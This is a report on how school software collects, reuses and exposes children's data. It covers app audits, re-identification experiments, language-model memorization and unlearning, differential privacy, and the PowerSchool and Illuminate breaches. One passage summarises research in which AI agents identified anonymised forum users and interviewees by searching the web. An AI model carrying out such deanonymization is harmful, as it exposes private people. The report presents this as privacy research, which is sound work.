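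The proposal would partly fill a gap in New Mexico law, which, as the legislative staff report *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (LESC, 2026) noted in May, did not define the state's approach to AI in public education. Existing contracts would be exempt for an ordinary reason, which is that vendors set their prices under the old rules and could sue over new ones. But the exemption would leave Amira, the product at the center of the dispute, under its current terms unless the state or a district negotiated better ones. The department is already taking proposals for future reading and mathematics assessments, so the rule could apply to the contract that replaces Amira's if the department adopts the rule before signing that contract.

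## What audits of school software found it collecting

Finding out what school software collects requires testing it, because a contract only sets out what the vendor may collect. Researchers have tested well over a thousand school apps since 2021, mostly by examining their code or recording the data that leaves a phone or laptop. These audits have found a good deal of advertising and analytics code but almost no evidence about AI training.

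### What an event log contains

Software usually records telemetry as a series of events. Each event has a time, an identifier for the user or device, an action, and some context, such as the exercise on the screen. Owen's tutor might store these five events from a single day:

| Time | User and device | Action | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:12 | student 48213, laptop 0977 | started session | school network |
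| 10:07:45 | student 48213, laptop 0977 | retried word | "thorough", second attempt |
| 10:11:03 | student 48213, laptop 0977 | began typing | question 3, after 41 seconds |
| 10:13:20 | student 48213, laptop 0977 | returned to window | away for 95 seconds |
| 20:52:31 | student 48213, laptop 0977 | started session | home network B |

The vendor can infer little from one retry. If Owen also stumbles over "though" and "bought", it can infer that he has trouble with words spelled with "ough", and similar errors over a school term might suggest dyslexia.

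Question 3 was about the dog's collar, and Owen may have spent the 41-second pause thinking about his father. The pause and the 95 seconds away from the window could also indicate poor attention. A program that estimated attention from pauses would probably misjudge Owen's.

The last event shows Owen reading at nearly 9 p.m. on the second of two home networks. A month of such entries could show when he does his homework and which nights he spends at his father's, although he never typed any of this.

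Vendors often declare that they collect data on how students interact with their apps. In *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, Keith, Giboney and colleagues (2025) reviewed the privacy agreements that Utah districts had signed with vendors. Only students' names and network addresses appeared more often in these agreements than interaction data.

### How logs become training data

The tutor sends its events to the vendor's server, which stores them in a database, often with events from children in other districts. Before training a model, an engineer joins the events to the children's answers and the text of each exercise. The student number makes this possible, though a random code would work just as well.

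Each example then needs a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict. Companies often pay people to label data, but school exercises supply many labels automatically, such as a correct answer or a retry. Finally, a program fits the model, which means adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

Tutoring software has used logs in this way since the 1990s to estimate what a student knows. One common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, starts with a probability *p* that the student has mastered a skill. It also uses the probability *s* that a student who has the skill slips and makes an error, and the probability *g* that a student without it guesses correctly. After an error, the new estimate is:

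*p* × *s* / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*)]

Suppose the tutor starts with a 50% estimate that Owen can read "ough" words, a 10% chance of a slip and a 20% chance of a lucky guess. When he misreads "thorough", the estimate falls to about 11%. The method then allows for what he may have learned from the correction. If he has a 10% chance of learning the skill at each attempt, the estimate rises to 20%, and the tutor gives him more practice.

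This calculation is part of running the service. Training is when the vendor finds the rates for slips, guesses and learning that best predict the past answers of thousands of children. If those include Owen's answers, the vendor is using his data for product improvement. Training produces a few numbers for each skill, and nobody could recover his sentence about the dog from them. Newer versions use neural networks with many more parameters, but they still typically predict whether the next answer will be right.

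Training a generative model requires different data. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a text, so each word Owen types can serve as the label for the words before it, even if his answer is wrong and the developer doesn't have his scores. Logs can help later. If children tend to succeed after one kind of hint and give up after another, engineers can adjust the model to produce more of the first kind.

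Clicks and pauses are therefore much less useful than conversations for training a general-purpose language model. A vendor that promises to reuse only clicks and timings gives up most of the data that the developer of such a model would want from Owen.

Vendors usually describe this process briefly. Amira Learning explains in more detail than most how it trained its reading software, and it describes the same steps, except that people supplied the labels.

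Companies also reuse logs for purposes other than training AI. Securly, which sells software for monitoring students' devices, analyzed AI conversations on school-issued devices in 1,312 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. Its *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was the most popular model and that about 80% of the conversations were educationally appropriate. The analysis has some public value because most other research on students' use of AI relies on surveys (Education Week, 2026). It also advertises Securly's product, and it means a company other than the chatbot's maker was processing what the students typed.

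### Audits from 2021 and 2022

Between March and August 2021, the campaign group Human Rights Watch examined online learning products that 49 governments had endorsed while schools were closed. Its report *Governments Harm Children's Rights in Online Learning* (2022) said that 146 of 164 products, or 89%, appeared to risk or infringe children's rights through their data practices. In July 2022, the group gave the figures as 145 of 163 products, which it said "surveilled or had the capacity to surveil" children (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

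Human Rights Watch's *Read Me* explains that its researchers examined the code of 73 apps to find out what each was able to do. An outside specialist also ran eight of the apps and recorded what they sent. For websites, the group mostly used Blacklight, a scanner that loads a page and records the trackers on it. The website results are therefore based on observed behavior, while most of the app results show only what the apps could do.

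Human Rights Watch sent its findings to 95 education technology companies, of which 48 replied, and 196 advertising technology companies, of which 78 replied. Several education companies denied collecting children's data, and some said their products weren't meant for children. Advertising companies denied knowing that they received the data and said their clients were responsible for not sending it. If these denials were sincere, neither group was checking whether children's data was being collected and sent to advertisers.

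The *2022 K12 Edtech Safety Benchmark* (Knapp and LeVasseur, 2022), a later and larger American audit for the nonprofit Internet Safety Labs, covered 13 schools in each state and the District of Columbia. The schools recommended or required 1,722 apps, and the researchers scored 1,357 of them. The audit's best-known finding is that 96% of apps share children's personal information with third parties.

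That overstates what the testers observed. The 96% combines the two worst of their three safety ratings, and an app could get one of these just for containing a software kit from Google or Apple. In *Testimony for Vermont H.650*, LeVasseur (2026) gave state legislators lower figures for observed traffic. Testers saw 68% of the apps send data to Google, 36% to Apple and 33% to Facebook. These shares are still high, though data sent to Google may be anything from a crash report to an advertising identifier.

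At least 28% of the apps in the sample, including Spotify and The New York Times, were not made for children. Internet Safety Labs later searched the recorded traffic for registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. It found them in 16% of 1,541 apps, compared with 2% of 296 strictly educational apps. The researchers couldn't score some apps that needed a school login or payment, so they probably missed many products like Owen's tutor.

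Certified apps did not get better ratings. LeVasseur's figures include 61 apps certified under COPPA "safe harbor" programs, private schemes approved by the FTC. Internet Safety Labs rated 74% of these apps "Do Not Use", compared with 56% of apps that had no certification or privacy pledge. Both percentages exclude the custom apps that districts commission for announcements. However, none of the certified apps showed ads based on browsing history, so certification may have prevented some of the worst practices while leaving other companies' code in place.

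### Utah's comparison of contracts and traffic

In the most useful recent audit, done for Utah's state school board, Keith and colleagues identified more than 3,000 apps in the state's schools and selected 100 to test. Testers posed as a student under 13, used each app for about 15 to 20 minutes and recorded its network traffic. They then compared the traffic with the data listed in the vendor's agreement.

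In 44 of the 85 entries with a standard agreement (52%), the product collected at least one type of data that the agreement didn't list. A few products appear more than once, mostly because the researchers tested student and teacher accounts separately. They also found that 61% of apps shared data with third parties and 36% with advertising companies. One app sent data to 54 such companies.

The 52% figure includes some trivial mismatches. Loom, a video tool, exceeded its agreement partly by collecting usernames and passwords, which anyone who logs in has to supply. Some vendors had left the list blank, so anything they collected counted as a mismatch. The form also had no box for unique identifiers, which companies use to recognize a person over time and which apps shared with advertisers more often than any other data.

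Other mismatches were more serious. Through a teacher account, one unnamed app collected 13 types of student data that its agreement didn't list, including ethnicity and family income status, and sent all of them to an outside company. On average, the agreements listed only three types of data. Even an innocent omission undermines a district's consent, because the district can't knowingly approve collection of data the vendor didn't list.

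The state board asked 50 vendors to explain why their lists didn't match the traffic. Thirteen gave an adequate explanation, usually that the testers had used an ordinary commercial account, where vendors ask for more information than in a school account. Another 31 signed a new agreement or promised to. This made the paperwork accurate by changing the agreement to fit the software, so a child's data may have flowed exactly as before.

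Of 36 vendors, 20 replied that their student or education versions had no advertising, or no targeted advertising. The researchers believed many of them but couldn't tell which version Utah's schools were using. One vendor offered no student version on its website until the investigators pressed it to explain its data sharing, and the link to that version was small and easy to miss.

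## Experiments on anonymized data and on what models retain

Vendors often promise to remove children's names before they reuse data, and FERPA lets them share the remaining data without consent if they reasonably determine that it no longer identifies a student. Researchers can test such a determination by trying to re-identify the students. They have published such experiments on course records and learning logs since at least 2021, so Sparks was mistaken to write in September 2026 that no research of this kind had used student data specifically. But Sparks was writing mainly about AI models, and most re-identification research on those does use data from people who aren't students.

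### How a few details single out one student

Suppose Owen's district has 10,000 students, and a vendor releases a data set about them without names. It lists each student's grade (13 possible values), sex (2), school (20) and day of the month of birth (about 30). These make 13 × 2 × 20 × 30 = 15,600 combinations. If all of them are equally likely, any one other student has a 1 in 15,600 chance of sharing Owen's combination. The chance that none of the other 9,999 students shares it is:

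(1 − 1/15,600)^9,999 ≈ e^(−9,999/15,600) ≈ 0.53

About 53% of the students therefore have a combination that no other student shares. Adding one more attribute with ten values, such as reading level, raises the number of possible combinations to 156,000 and the share of students with a unique combination to about 94%.

Real attributes are unevenly distributed and correlated, which changes these figures. Most schools teach only some grades, and if each of the 20 schools taught six, only 7,200 combinations could occur and the 53% would fall to about 25%. Reading level depends partly on grade, so it would distinguish students less than ten equally likely values would. Uneven distribution tends to protect children with common traits and expose the rest. The only fifth grader in the district who reads at a twelfth-grade level is easy to find however many students there are. With enough attributes,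 almost everyone is identifiable. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) cites a 2019 estimate that 15 attributes could identify 99.98% of Americans.

Even if Owen is the only pupil with a particular combination of details, someone has to know those details from elsewhere to identify him. But a person can also learn something about Owen without singling out his record. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a table that links everyone in their twenties to the same entry, "Colds". Similarly, if all four boys who match Owen's details have dyslexia, someone who knows those details can infer that Owen has it too.

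### Course records and learning logs

A common defense against this kind of matching is *k*-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others on the details an outsider might know. Harvard and MIT applied it with *k* = 5 when they released records of 476,532 people who had taken courses on their online platform, edX. They designed the release to comply with FERPA, and professors with expertise in privacy and statistics oversaw it.

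In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) found that the protection failed once someone combined details from several courses. The universities had protected each course separately, so that a student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts in one course matched those of at least four other people. When details from all 16 courses were combined, 7.1% of the students were unique. Many had left parts of their profiles blank, which made matches uncertain. Allowing for that, Cohen put the share at 1.9%, or 9,125 people.

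Cohen then tried to find 135 of the most distinctive students by comparing their course certificates with LinkedIn profiles, using a $119.95 subscription. The search identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. The data set showed that all three had signed up for a course and failed to complete it, which people don't usually disclose on LinkedIn. The success rate was low, and the method depended on people advertising their certificates. Even so, Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the data set with a heavily redacted one.

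Classmates could recognize students in the data more easily than strangers could. Cohen found 120 students whose forum post counts were enough to distinguish them, and at least 23 classmates could have recognized each one. In an ordinary school, too, the people most able to recognize Owen in a data set are likely those who already know him.

In *De-identification is Insufficient to Protect Student Privacy*, Yacobson, Fuhrman and colleagues (2021) linked de-identified data from schoolchildren with publicly available school data and discovered sensitive information about the students. Suppose a school's website announces a fifth-grade field trip. A group of students who all stop using the software that day is probably the fifth grade.

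Learning logs like Owen's are especially easy to match because they contain so many exact times. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) examined four months of logs, with codes in place of names, from an e-book system that 752 Japanese secondary students used. It calculated how many moments of activity an outsider would need to know to single out one student. Four moments, each accurate to the minute, were enough for 91.3% of the students on average. In two much larger data sets from language-learning apps, the share leveled off below 60% in one and below 30% in the other.

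This test assumed that the outsider knew the student was in the data and when the student had been active. Someone who lives with Owen or sits beside him could plausibly know both, as could anyone who follows an older student's posts about homework. An engineer at an AI company is much less likely to know either.

In the same experiment, rounding the times to dates left almost nobody unique in three of the four data sets, even to someone who knew eight dates. The exception was a university course with only 51 students, where a few dates still singled out several of them. A vendor that wants to study how long children hesitate could perhaps keep the length of each pause and discard the time of day.

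Ito and colleagues also explained to 19 university students that someone could identify them from coded logs. None of them had known this, and five became less willing to share their data.

*Privacy Preservation and Identity Tracing Prevention in AI-Driven Eye Tracking* (2025) describes an experiment that compared children with adults, which most of these experiments don't do. After removing identifying details from records of physical activity, the researchers could still match 69.8% of the children and 85.6% of the adults.

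### Recognizing people from what they write

Owen's conversations with the tutor are harder to anonymize than his clicks because identifying details can appear anywhere in them. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) warns that children may unintentionally tell a chatbot their names, ages and locations, and that a friendly design can encourage them to share more. Software can remove many of these details, but it would leave in the story about Owen's father and the dog.

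Connecting such a story to a name used to take a person hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names and links removed, and had the agents search the web to identify each user. The agents correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

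Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because the test required people who had publicly linked their forum account to LinkedIn. The method did much worse in a harder test, which involved matching accounts belonging to the same person across film discussions on Reddit. When the researchers required 99% of the proposed matches to be correct, the method found only 2.8% of the true matches.

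Another of their tests used material closer to a tutoring log, partly redacted transcripts that Anthropic had published of scientists talking to an AI interviewer. An agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research. An agent searching the web for Owen would probably find very little, because a ten-year-old usually hasn't published anything under his own name, as scientists do. Someone with a class list and a few of his other essays would have a better chance of identifying him.

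Two months after Sparks's article, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something like this with students in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*. They took questions that students had posted on course forums at a large American university and used software to rank 6,231 possible authors for each question by comparing it with the students' other posts. The most successful program scored about 70 times better than chance on a measure that gives most credit for ranking the right author at or near the top. With so many candidates, that score still means the program ranked the right student first for at most about one post in ten.

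The researchers then had a language model rewrite each post in the style of a group of similar students. The score fell to about 35 times chance. A blunter method reduced it to about 21 times chance but made the posts sound less like students, a drawback for a developer who wants to train a tutor on realistic questions. Classifiers trained on the group-style rewrites lost at most 1.8 points of accuracy. Rewriting therefore seems worth doing, though it left much of each author's style in place and did not remove names, which a school would have to remove separately.

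A company may also learn things about a child without knowing who the child is. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about 5,600 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 and had it guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. It was right about 82% of the time on average, but most of the students were native speakers, and answering "native" every time would have scored higher in five of the six sets of essays. The model guessed gender for only 8% of the essays, but about 92% of those guesses were right.

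One essay may contain too little information. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what a chatbot can infer about someone may accumulate over repeated conversations, and Owen uses his tutor every day.

### What a model retains after training

Even if a vendor never shares Owen's transcripts, it could expose them by training a model on them. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data exactly or almost exactly, which researchers call memorization.

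*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a sentence doesn't show that a model memorized it, because a model can also produce predictable text that it never saw. The paper proposes measuring how likely the model is to produce similar text from outside its training data, and counting a sentence as memorized only if the model is clearly more likely to produce it than the similar text. If Owen's mother found a chatbot writing "my dad took our dog when he moved out", she would have only weak evidence of memorization, since thousands of people could have written that sentence. A sentence with the dog's unusual name and the street where they lived would be much stronger evidence.

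Larger models memorize more of their training data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the memorization rate rises by a roughly constant amount each time model size is multiplied by a given factor. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared models with one billion and three billion parameters. The smaller one reproduced exact passages too rarely for a reliable comparison, but it also performed worse at its tasks. A vendor can therefore lower the risk by choosing a smaller model, though it would work less well for the children who use it.

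A model is also much more likely to recite a famous poem, which appears many times in a large training set, than Owen's sentence, which would appear once. But exact repetition isn't the only cause of memorization, and tests that look only for exact copies miss cases where a model retells a story in slightly different words. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes researchers moving toward measuring these looser forms of memorization.

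The evidence is mixed on how the timing of data in training affects memorization. *Extracting alignment data in open models* cites a 2022 finding that models are more likely to memorize data that appears later in training. In *Don't Forget!* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model did much of its memorizing early on. A vendor therefore can't rely on placing children's data early or late in training to keep it safe.

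A company with a few million tutoring transcripts would probably fine-tune an existing language model rather than build one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data, often with several passes over the same text, so the model would be trained on Owen's sentence more than once. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* says there is relatively little research on how exact memorization grows with the size of fine-tuned models, so districts have the least guidance on the kind of training a school vendor is most likely to do.

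### Removing a child's data from a trained model

Deleting Owen's recording and transcript doesn't remove their effect on a model the vendor has already trained. Retraining the model without them does. This is quick for a small model, such as one that estimates how often children slip or guess on each reading skill, but for a large language model it could mean repeating months of expensive work.

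A vendor can prepare for deletion requests by splitting its training data among several smaller models and combining their answers. If it has to delete a child's data, it retrains only the model that used that data. However, each model learns from less data, which usually makes it less accurate.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. Engineers adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. They might train it to give a different answer where it used to repeat Owen's sentence, while checking that it still performs well on other children's stories. Ideally, nobody could tell the result from a model retrained without his data.

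It is hard to confirm that the information is gone. A model can stop repeating a passage in ordinary use but keep traces of it, and the passage may reappear after further training or after engineers compress the model to run on cheaper hardware. If a vendor told Owen's mother that its model had "forgotten" him, she would need to know whether anyone had tested the model after such changes. The FTC's order against Edmodo avoided this problem by requiring the company to delete whole models, but a company would be unlikely to do that for one child.

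Removing names can make deletion harder still. *The Right To Be Forgotten and Educational Data Mining* describes de-identification as standard practice for sharing data. Once a vendor has thoroughly de-identified Owen's records, it may no longer be able to find them if his mother asks to have them deleted. The vendor could keep a list that connects codes to children, but anyone who obtained both the list and the data could then identify the children.

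### Ways to lower the risk and what they cost

The simplest protection is aggregation, which replaces individual records with totals or averages. A report that 38% of 20,000 fifth graders gave up on a paragraph gives the vendor a reason to rewrite it and reveals practically nothing about Owen. The same is true of crash rates and the average time children take to finish a story. Nobody could reconstruct a conversation from these figures. For this kind of product improvement, there is a good argument that reuse is harmless, and a parent who objected would need a reason other than the risk of exposure.

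Aggregation fails mainly when groups are small or when someone can compare two reports. Suppose the average reading score in Owen's class of 25 is 71. After he moves away, the average for the remaining 24 is 72. Anyone with both figures can work out that Owen scored 47, since 25 × 71 − 24 × 72 = 47. According to federal guidance that Cohen quotes, statisticians consider three students the absolute minimum for a published group, and minimums of five or ten reduce the risk further. None of these minimums would have prevented this subtraction, because both groups have more than ten students.

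Differential privacy deals with such comparisons by adding random noise. Its aim, as Ito and colleagues explain it, is that the conclusions from an analysis should not meaningfully depend on any one person's participation. Formally, a method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and for any set of possible results *S*:

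Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including Owen's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely than leaving them out. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether he took part or what he wrote. A larger ε gives weaker protection. *Differentially Private Data-Driven Markov Chain Modeling* (2026) applies the technique to grades in a calculus course with 98 students. The strongest protection its method allowed was still fairly loose, with an ε of 2.255 and a δ of 0.0026. At that setting, including one student could make a result about nine and a half times as likely, plus a small allowance for δ.

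This protection makes results less accurate, especially for small groups. With an ε of 0.5, a standard method of adding noise changes a count by two students on average. That hardly matters in a count of 3,000 English learners across a state, but it makes a count of three in one classroom useless. The protection also weakens each time a vendor publishes another result about the same children, because the values of ε add up.

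Engineers can train models with differential privacy too, by limiting how much each example can change the parameters and adding noise to the changes. This restricts memorization but tends to make the model less accurate, especially for people who resemble few others in the data. A reading tutor trained this way might understand children with uncommon accents less well. A district should ask whether the privacy guarantee covers all of a child's data together or only each sentence separately, because Owen may contribute hundreds of sentences in a year.

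Even a strong guarantee doesn't stop the vendor from learning about groups, so it could still apply what it learned from other children to Owen.

Synthetic data replaces real records with invented ones that follow similar patterns. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data Generation* (2022) shows how to generate artificial learning logs and measure the risk of re-identification. It also finds that renumbering student IDs or dropping some rows does not ensure privacy. Synthetic records can still be unsafe, because a program trained on real children's records can copy an unusual child's too closely. Making the records less specific lowers that risk but also removes some of the rare difficulties a tutor needs to recognize.

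Blurring real records also loses useful information. Stinar, Xiong and Bosch, in *An Approach to Improve k-Anonymization Practices in Educational Data Mining*, tested *k*-anonymity on five education data sets. Blurring the least useful details most made predictions about 31% more accurate on average than ordinary *k*-anonymization did. Careless anonymization evidently discards much information that could help students, and a vendor that complains about this loss may not have looked for a better method.

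### Gaps in the research on younger children

The experiments on students' writing used essays from grades 6 to 12 and posts from university and online courses. None tried to identify elementary school children from conversations with an AI tutor. Ten-year-olds write less than adults and leave fewer traces online, which should make them harder for a stranger to find. But they may say more about their families than an adult would.

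The memorization studies mostly concern models that were trained on general text and that researchers can inspect. They don't measure how often a commercial reading tutor repeats what children have told it, or how much a speech recognition model retains of a child's voice. They also can't measure future risk. A data set that is safe today will still exist when Owen is 30. By then he may have a public profile to match it against, and matching software will probably be much better.

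A vendor could answer some of these questions before it used any child's data in a product. For example, it could add made-up conversations with invented children to the training data and check whether the trained model repeats them. If the model repeated an invented child's address, the district would have good reason to expect a model trained on Owen's conversations to repeat his.

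## Documented breaches and misuse of student data

Since late 2021, hackers have stolen records about tens of millions of children from companies that schools had hired. Most of the children's districts had been allowed to share those records. Theft differs from a vendor choosing to reuse data, but both show how much protection the district's decision gave children.

### The PowerSchool theft

PowerSchool runs the most commonly used student information system in American schools, according to *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025). Such a system holds a district's main student records, including addresses, guardians and medical notes. A district can hardly operate without one, so giving PowerSchool these records is one of the clearest cases of sharing data to run a service.

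In December 2024, a thief used a stolen login to enter a PowerSchool portal. The security company CrowdStrike's *Interim Fact Sheet for PowerSchool Group LLC* (2025) reports that the thief reached the student database through the portal's "Maintenance Access" feature, first on December 19 and last on December 28. PowerSchool learned of the intrusion on December 28. CrowdStrike's monitoring software was already running on PowerSchool's computers, but the thief used no malware, and the valid login probably made the theft look like ordinary support work. SecurityWeek reports that someone had also used the same login on the portal between August 16 and September 17.

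Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, stole the PowerSchool data. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, reports that Lane moved the data to a rented server in Ukraine. PowerSchool then received a threat to leak names, home addresses, Social Security numbers, medical information and passwords unless it paid about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. In October 2025, a judge sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution. The sentence also covered the extortion of a telecommunications company.

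PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that appeared to show someone deleting the data. The Record's *Toronto school district says data not deleted after ransom was paid* reports that in May 2025, extortionists wrote to school staff in North Carolina and Toronto with what PowerSchool believed was the same data. PowerSchool told K-12 Dive that the extortionists had contacted four districts. The company had known the thieves might keep a copy but thought paying was the best way to prevent the data from becoming public.

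Nobody has published a definitive count of the people affected. The extortionists claimed to have data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, but they had a reason to exaggerate. The North Carolina Department of Justice puts the national figure at more than 62 million people. Coverage of the lawsuits reports nearly 50 million students and teachers in 4,700 districts, while The Record counted more than 6,500 districts or individual schools, including some in Canada. Some totals may include former students or Canadians while others don't, and a child who changed districts could be counted twice.

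PowerSchool began notifying districts in January 2025, within weeks of discovering the theft. It offered students and staff two years of identity protection, with credit monitoring for adults. This helps if someone opens a bank account in a child's name, but it can't stop a violent parent from using the stolen files to find the new address of a family in hiding.

### Who could have prevented it

North Carolina officials said that neither their department nor local districts could have prevented the theft. Ontario's and Alberta's privacy commissioners, however, faulted school boards and other educational bodies for leaving security terms out of their contracts and for not checking PowerSchool's safeguards (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*, 2025). Some had also failed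 to limit support staff's remote access to the time needed to fix a particular problem. Ontario's commissioner found that some institutions had an "always on" setting for remote maintenance, according to Global News.

PowerSchool was responsible for the stolen login, but a school board that turned off remote access between repairs would have given the thief less time to use it. The commissioners also recognized that a single school board has little bargaining power, and asked their governments to help boards negotiate with vendors and assess the vendors' security. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) ended its own investigation after PowerSchool promised further improvements.

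Better contracts alone might not have protected the data. In May 2026, Newfoundland and Labrador's privacy commissioner found some weaknesses in the province's contract but concluded that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to do what it had promised. The education department had no adequate way to check whether PowerSchool was keeping its promises. The province's system held student records going back to 1995, so the theft probably affected people who had left school decades earlier.

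The same investigation found that the department had no legal authority to collect or keep the 244,917 provincial health insurance numbers in the stolen student records, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026). The commissioner recommended that the department stop collecting the numbers and remove them from student records.

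American families and school districts have sued PowerSchool, its owner Bain Capital and a contractor, Movate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026), they allege that Bain had PowerSchool move security work to contractors abroad, which required tools that let vendors bypass consent protocols and enter districts' computers. "Consent" here seems to mean a district's permission for remote access rather than a parent's agreement. In March 2026, the federal court in San Diego let many of the claims continue, including negligence claims against Bain.

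Judge Roger Benitez also let students and teachers proceed with a claim against Movate for breach of fiduciary duty, as Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports. If that claim succeeds, a company that handles school data could owe students a duty of loyalty even though it never dealt with them. So far the judge has only decided that the plaintiffs' allegations would be enough if they are true. The separate privacy suits over Naviance and PowerSchool's alleged profiling of students concern things the company allegedly did on purpose.

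### Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to track attendance, grades, behavior and signs of learning disabilities. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.* describes a breach that exposed data on more than 10.1 million students. The stolen files could show whether a child was homeless, in foster care or disabled, and what the child had done to get into trouble. Illuminate settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

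According to the complaint, the hacker got into Illuminate's systems on December 27, 2021 with the still-active login of an employee who had left in April 2018. The hacker copied 787 unencrypted database backups, and Illuminate noticed only on January 8, when several of its websites went down. A consultant had warned the company about its weak login controls two years earlier. Illuminate paid a ransom but did not get all of the data back, and it could not confirm that the hacker had deleted the rest.

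The districts had obtained reasonable promises. Illuminate told a New York district in 2020 that it would encrypt student data, as the state's Education Law 2-d required. It had also signed an industry privacy pledge, but the pledge's organizers removed it after the breach (THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022)). The FTC alleged that students, parents and districts had no way to discover for themselves that the security was poor. Owen's technology director could have read such a contract in full and still approved the product.

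Illuminate's own rules called for notice within 72 hours of confirming a breach. The first notices went out between March and July 2022. In October 2023, nearly two years after the theft, the company identified almost 387,000 more current and former students whose data the hacker had taken. The FTC blamed part of the delay on Illuminate's lack of a complete inventory of the student data it held.

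Illuminate also kept student data after districts' permission had run out. The breach exposed records from an Illinois district that had never used the product, and records from about 2011 to 2013 from a New York district that was no longer a customer. By 2021, Illuminate knew it had not deleted data that its contracts required it to delete.

California, New York and Connecticut settled with Illuminate in November 2025 for $5.1 million, which went to the states. New York received $1.7 million, or one dollar for each of its 1.7 million affected students. The number of affected students in California is less certain. *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives it as 3 million in one place and more than 434,000 in another. Illuminate also had to improve its security, and Connecticut's terms included a right to have data deleted.

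The FTC approved its final order against Illuminate on June 5, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The FTC did not fine the company, but required it to delete, within 90 days of the order taking effect, personal information that it didn't reasonably need for its contracts and that its customers hadn't asked it to keep. Illuminate also had to publish a schedule explaining why it keeps each kind of data and when it will delete it. The final version added a ban on collecting or keeping unnecessary data in future, a change that EPIC had urged (EPIC, *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026).

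The FTC exempted de-identified information from the deletion and minimization rules. The FTC's definition of de-identified information is stricter than FERPA's in one respect, because Illuminate must have safeguards against anyone, including its customers, re-identifying the students. But Illuminate can keep and use the de-identified data indefinitely, including to develop products.

The order also differs from the one against Edmodo, which had to delete models as well as data. Marashlian (2025), in *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education*, noted that neither the draft federal order nor the state settlements addressed any AI models Illuminate might have trained on student records. The omission is understandable, since the FTC charged Illuminate with weak security, false promises about security and late notice, not with training models on student data. Still, if Illuminate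 had trained a model on the New York records it should have deleted, the order would probably let it keep the model.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024, Los Angeles schools launched "Ed", an AI chatbot from a young company called AllHere. Ed was meant to give students and families information such as grades, attendance and bus schedules, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Lessons for Ed-Tech Companies in LAUSD's Far-Reaching AI Experiment*. The district, which had more than 560,000 students, agreed to a $6 million contract, paid $3 million, and stopped working with AllHere about three months after the launch.

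That summer, Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineer, told the news site The 74 that the chatbot put students' personal details into prompts even when the question didn't require them. He said it also shared those prompts with other companies unnecessarily and sent many of them to servers abroad, against district policy. These are one former employee's claims, and no court has ruled on them. If they are true, the district had approved a chatbot without agreeing to where the data went. Owen's district could easily make the same mistake with the developer of the tutor's language model.

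AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In November, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she defrauded investors of nearly $10 million, partly by claiming to serve districts that had never been customers (EdWeek Market Brief (2024); LA School Report). Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty. The charges do not concern student data, so a conviction would not show whether Whiteley was right.

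The investigation was still active in early 2026. In February, FBI agents searched a Florida property that reportedly belonged to Debra Kerr, who had helped AllHere win the contract (Fortune (2026)). The district put its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, on paid leave the same week. Carvalho has said he had no role in selecting AllHere. LA School Report describes an invitation from Kerr, his longtime friend, to a meeting between AllHere and district administrators five months before the board voted on the contract. A meeting doesn't show that the choice was improper, but when a district decides for parents, they have good reason to want to know how it chose. Education Week (2026) reported that at least one person connected with the company's transactions was cooperating with prosecutors in March. News outlets don't seem to have reported a verdict in Smith-Griffin's case.

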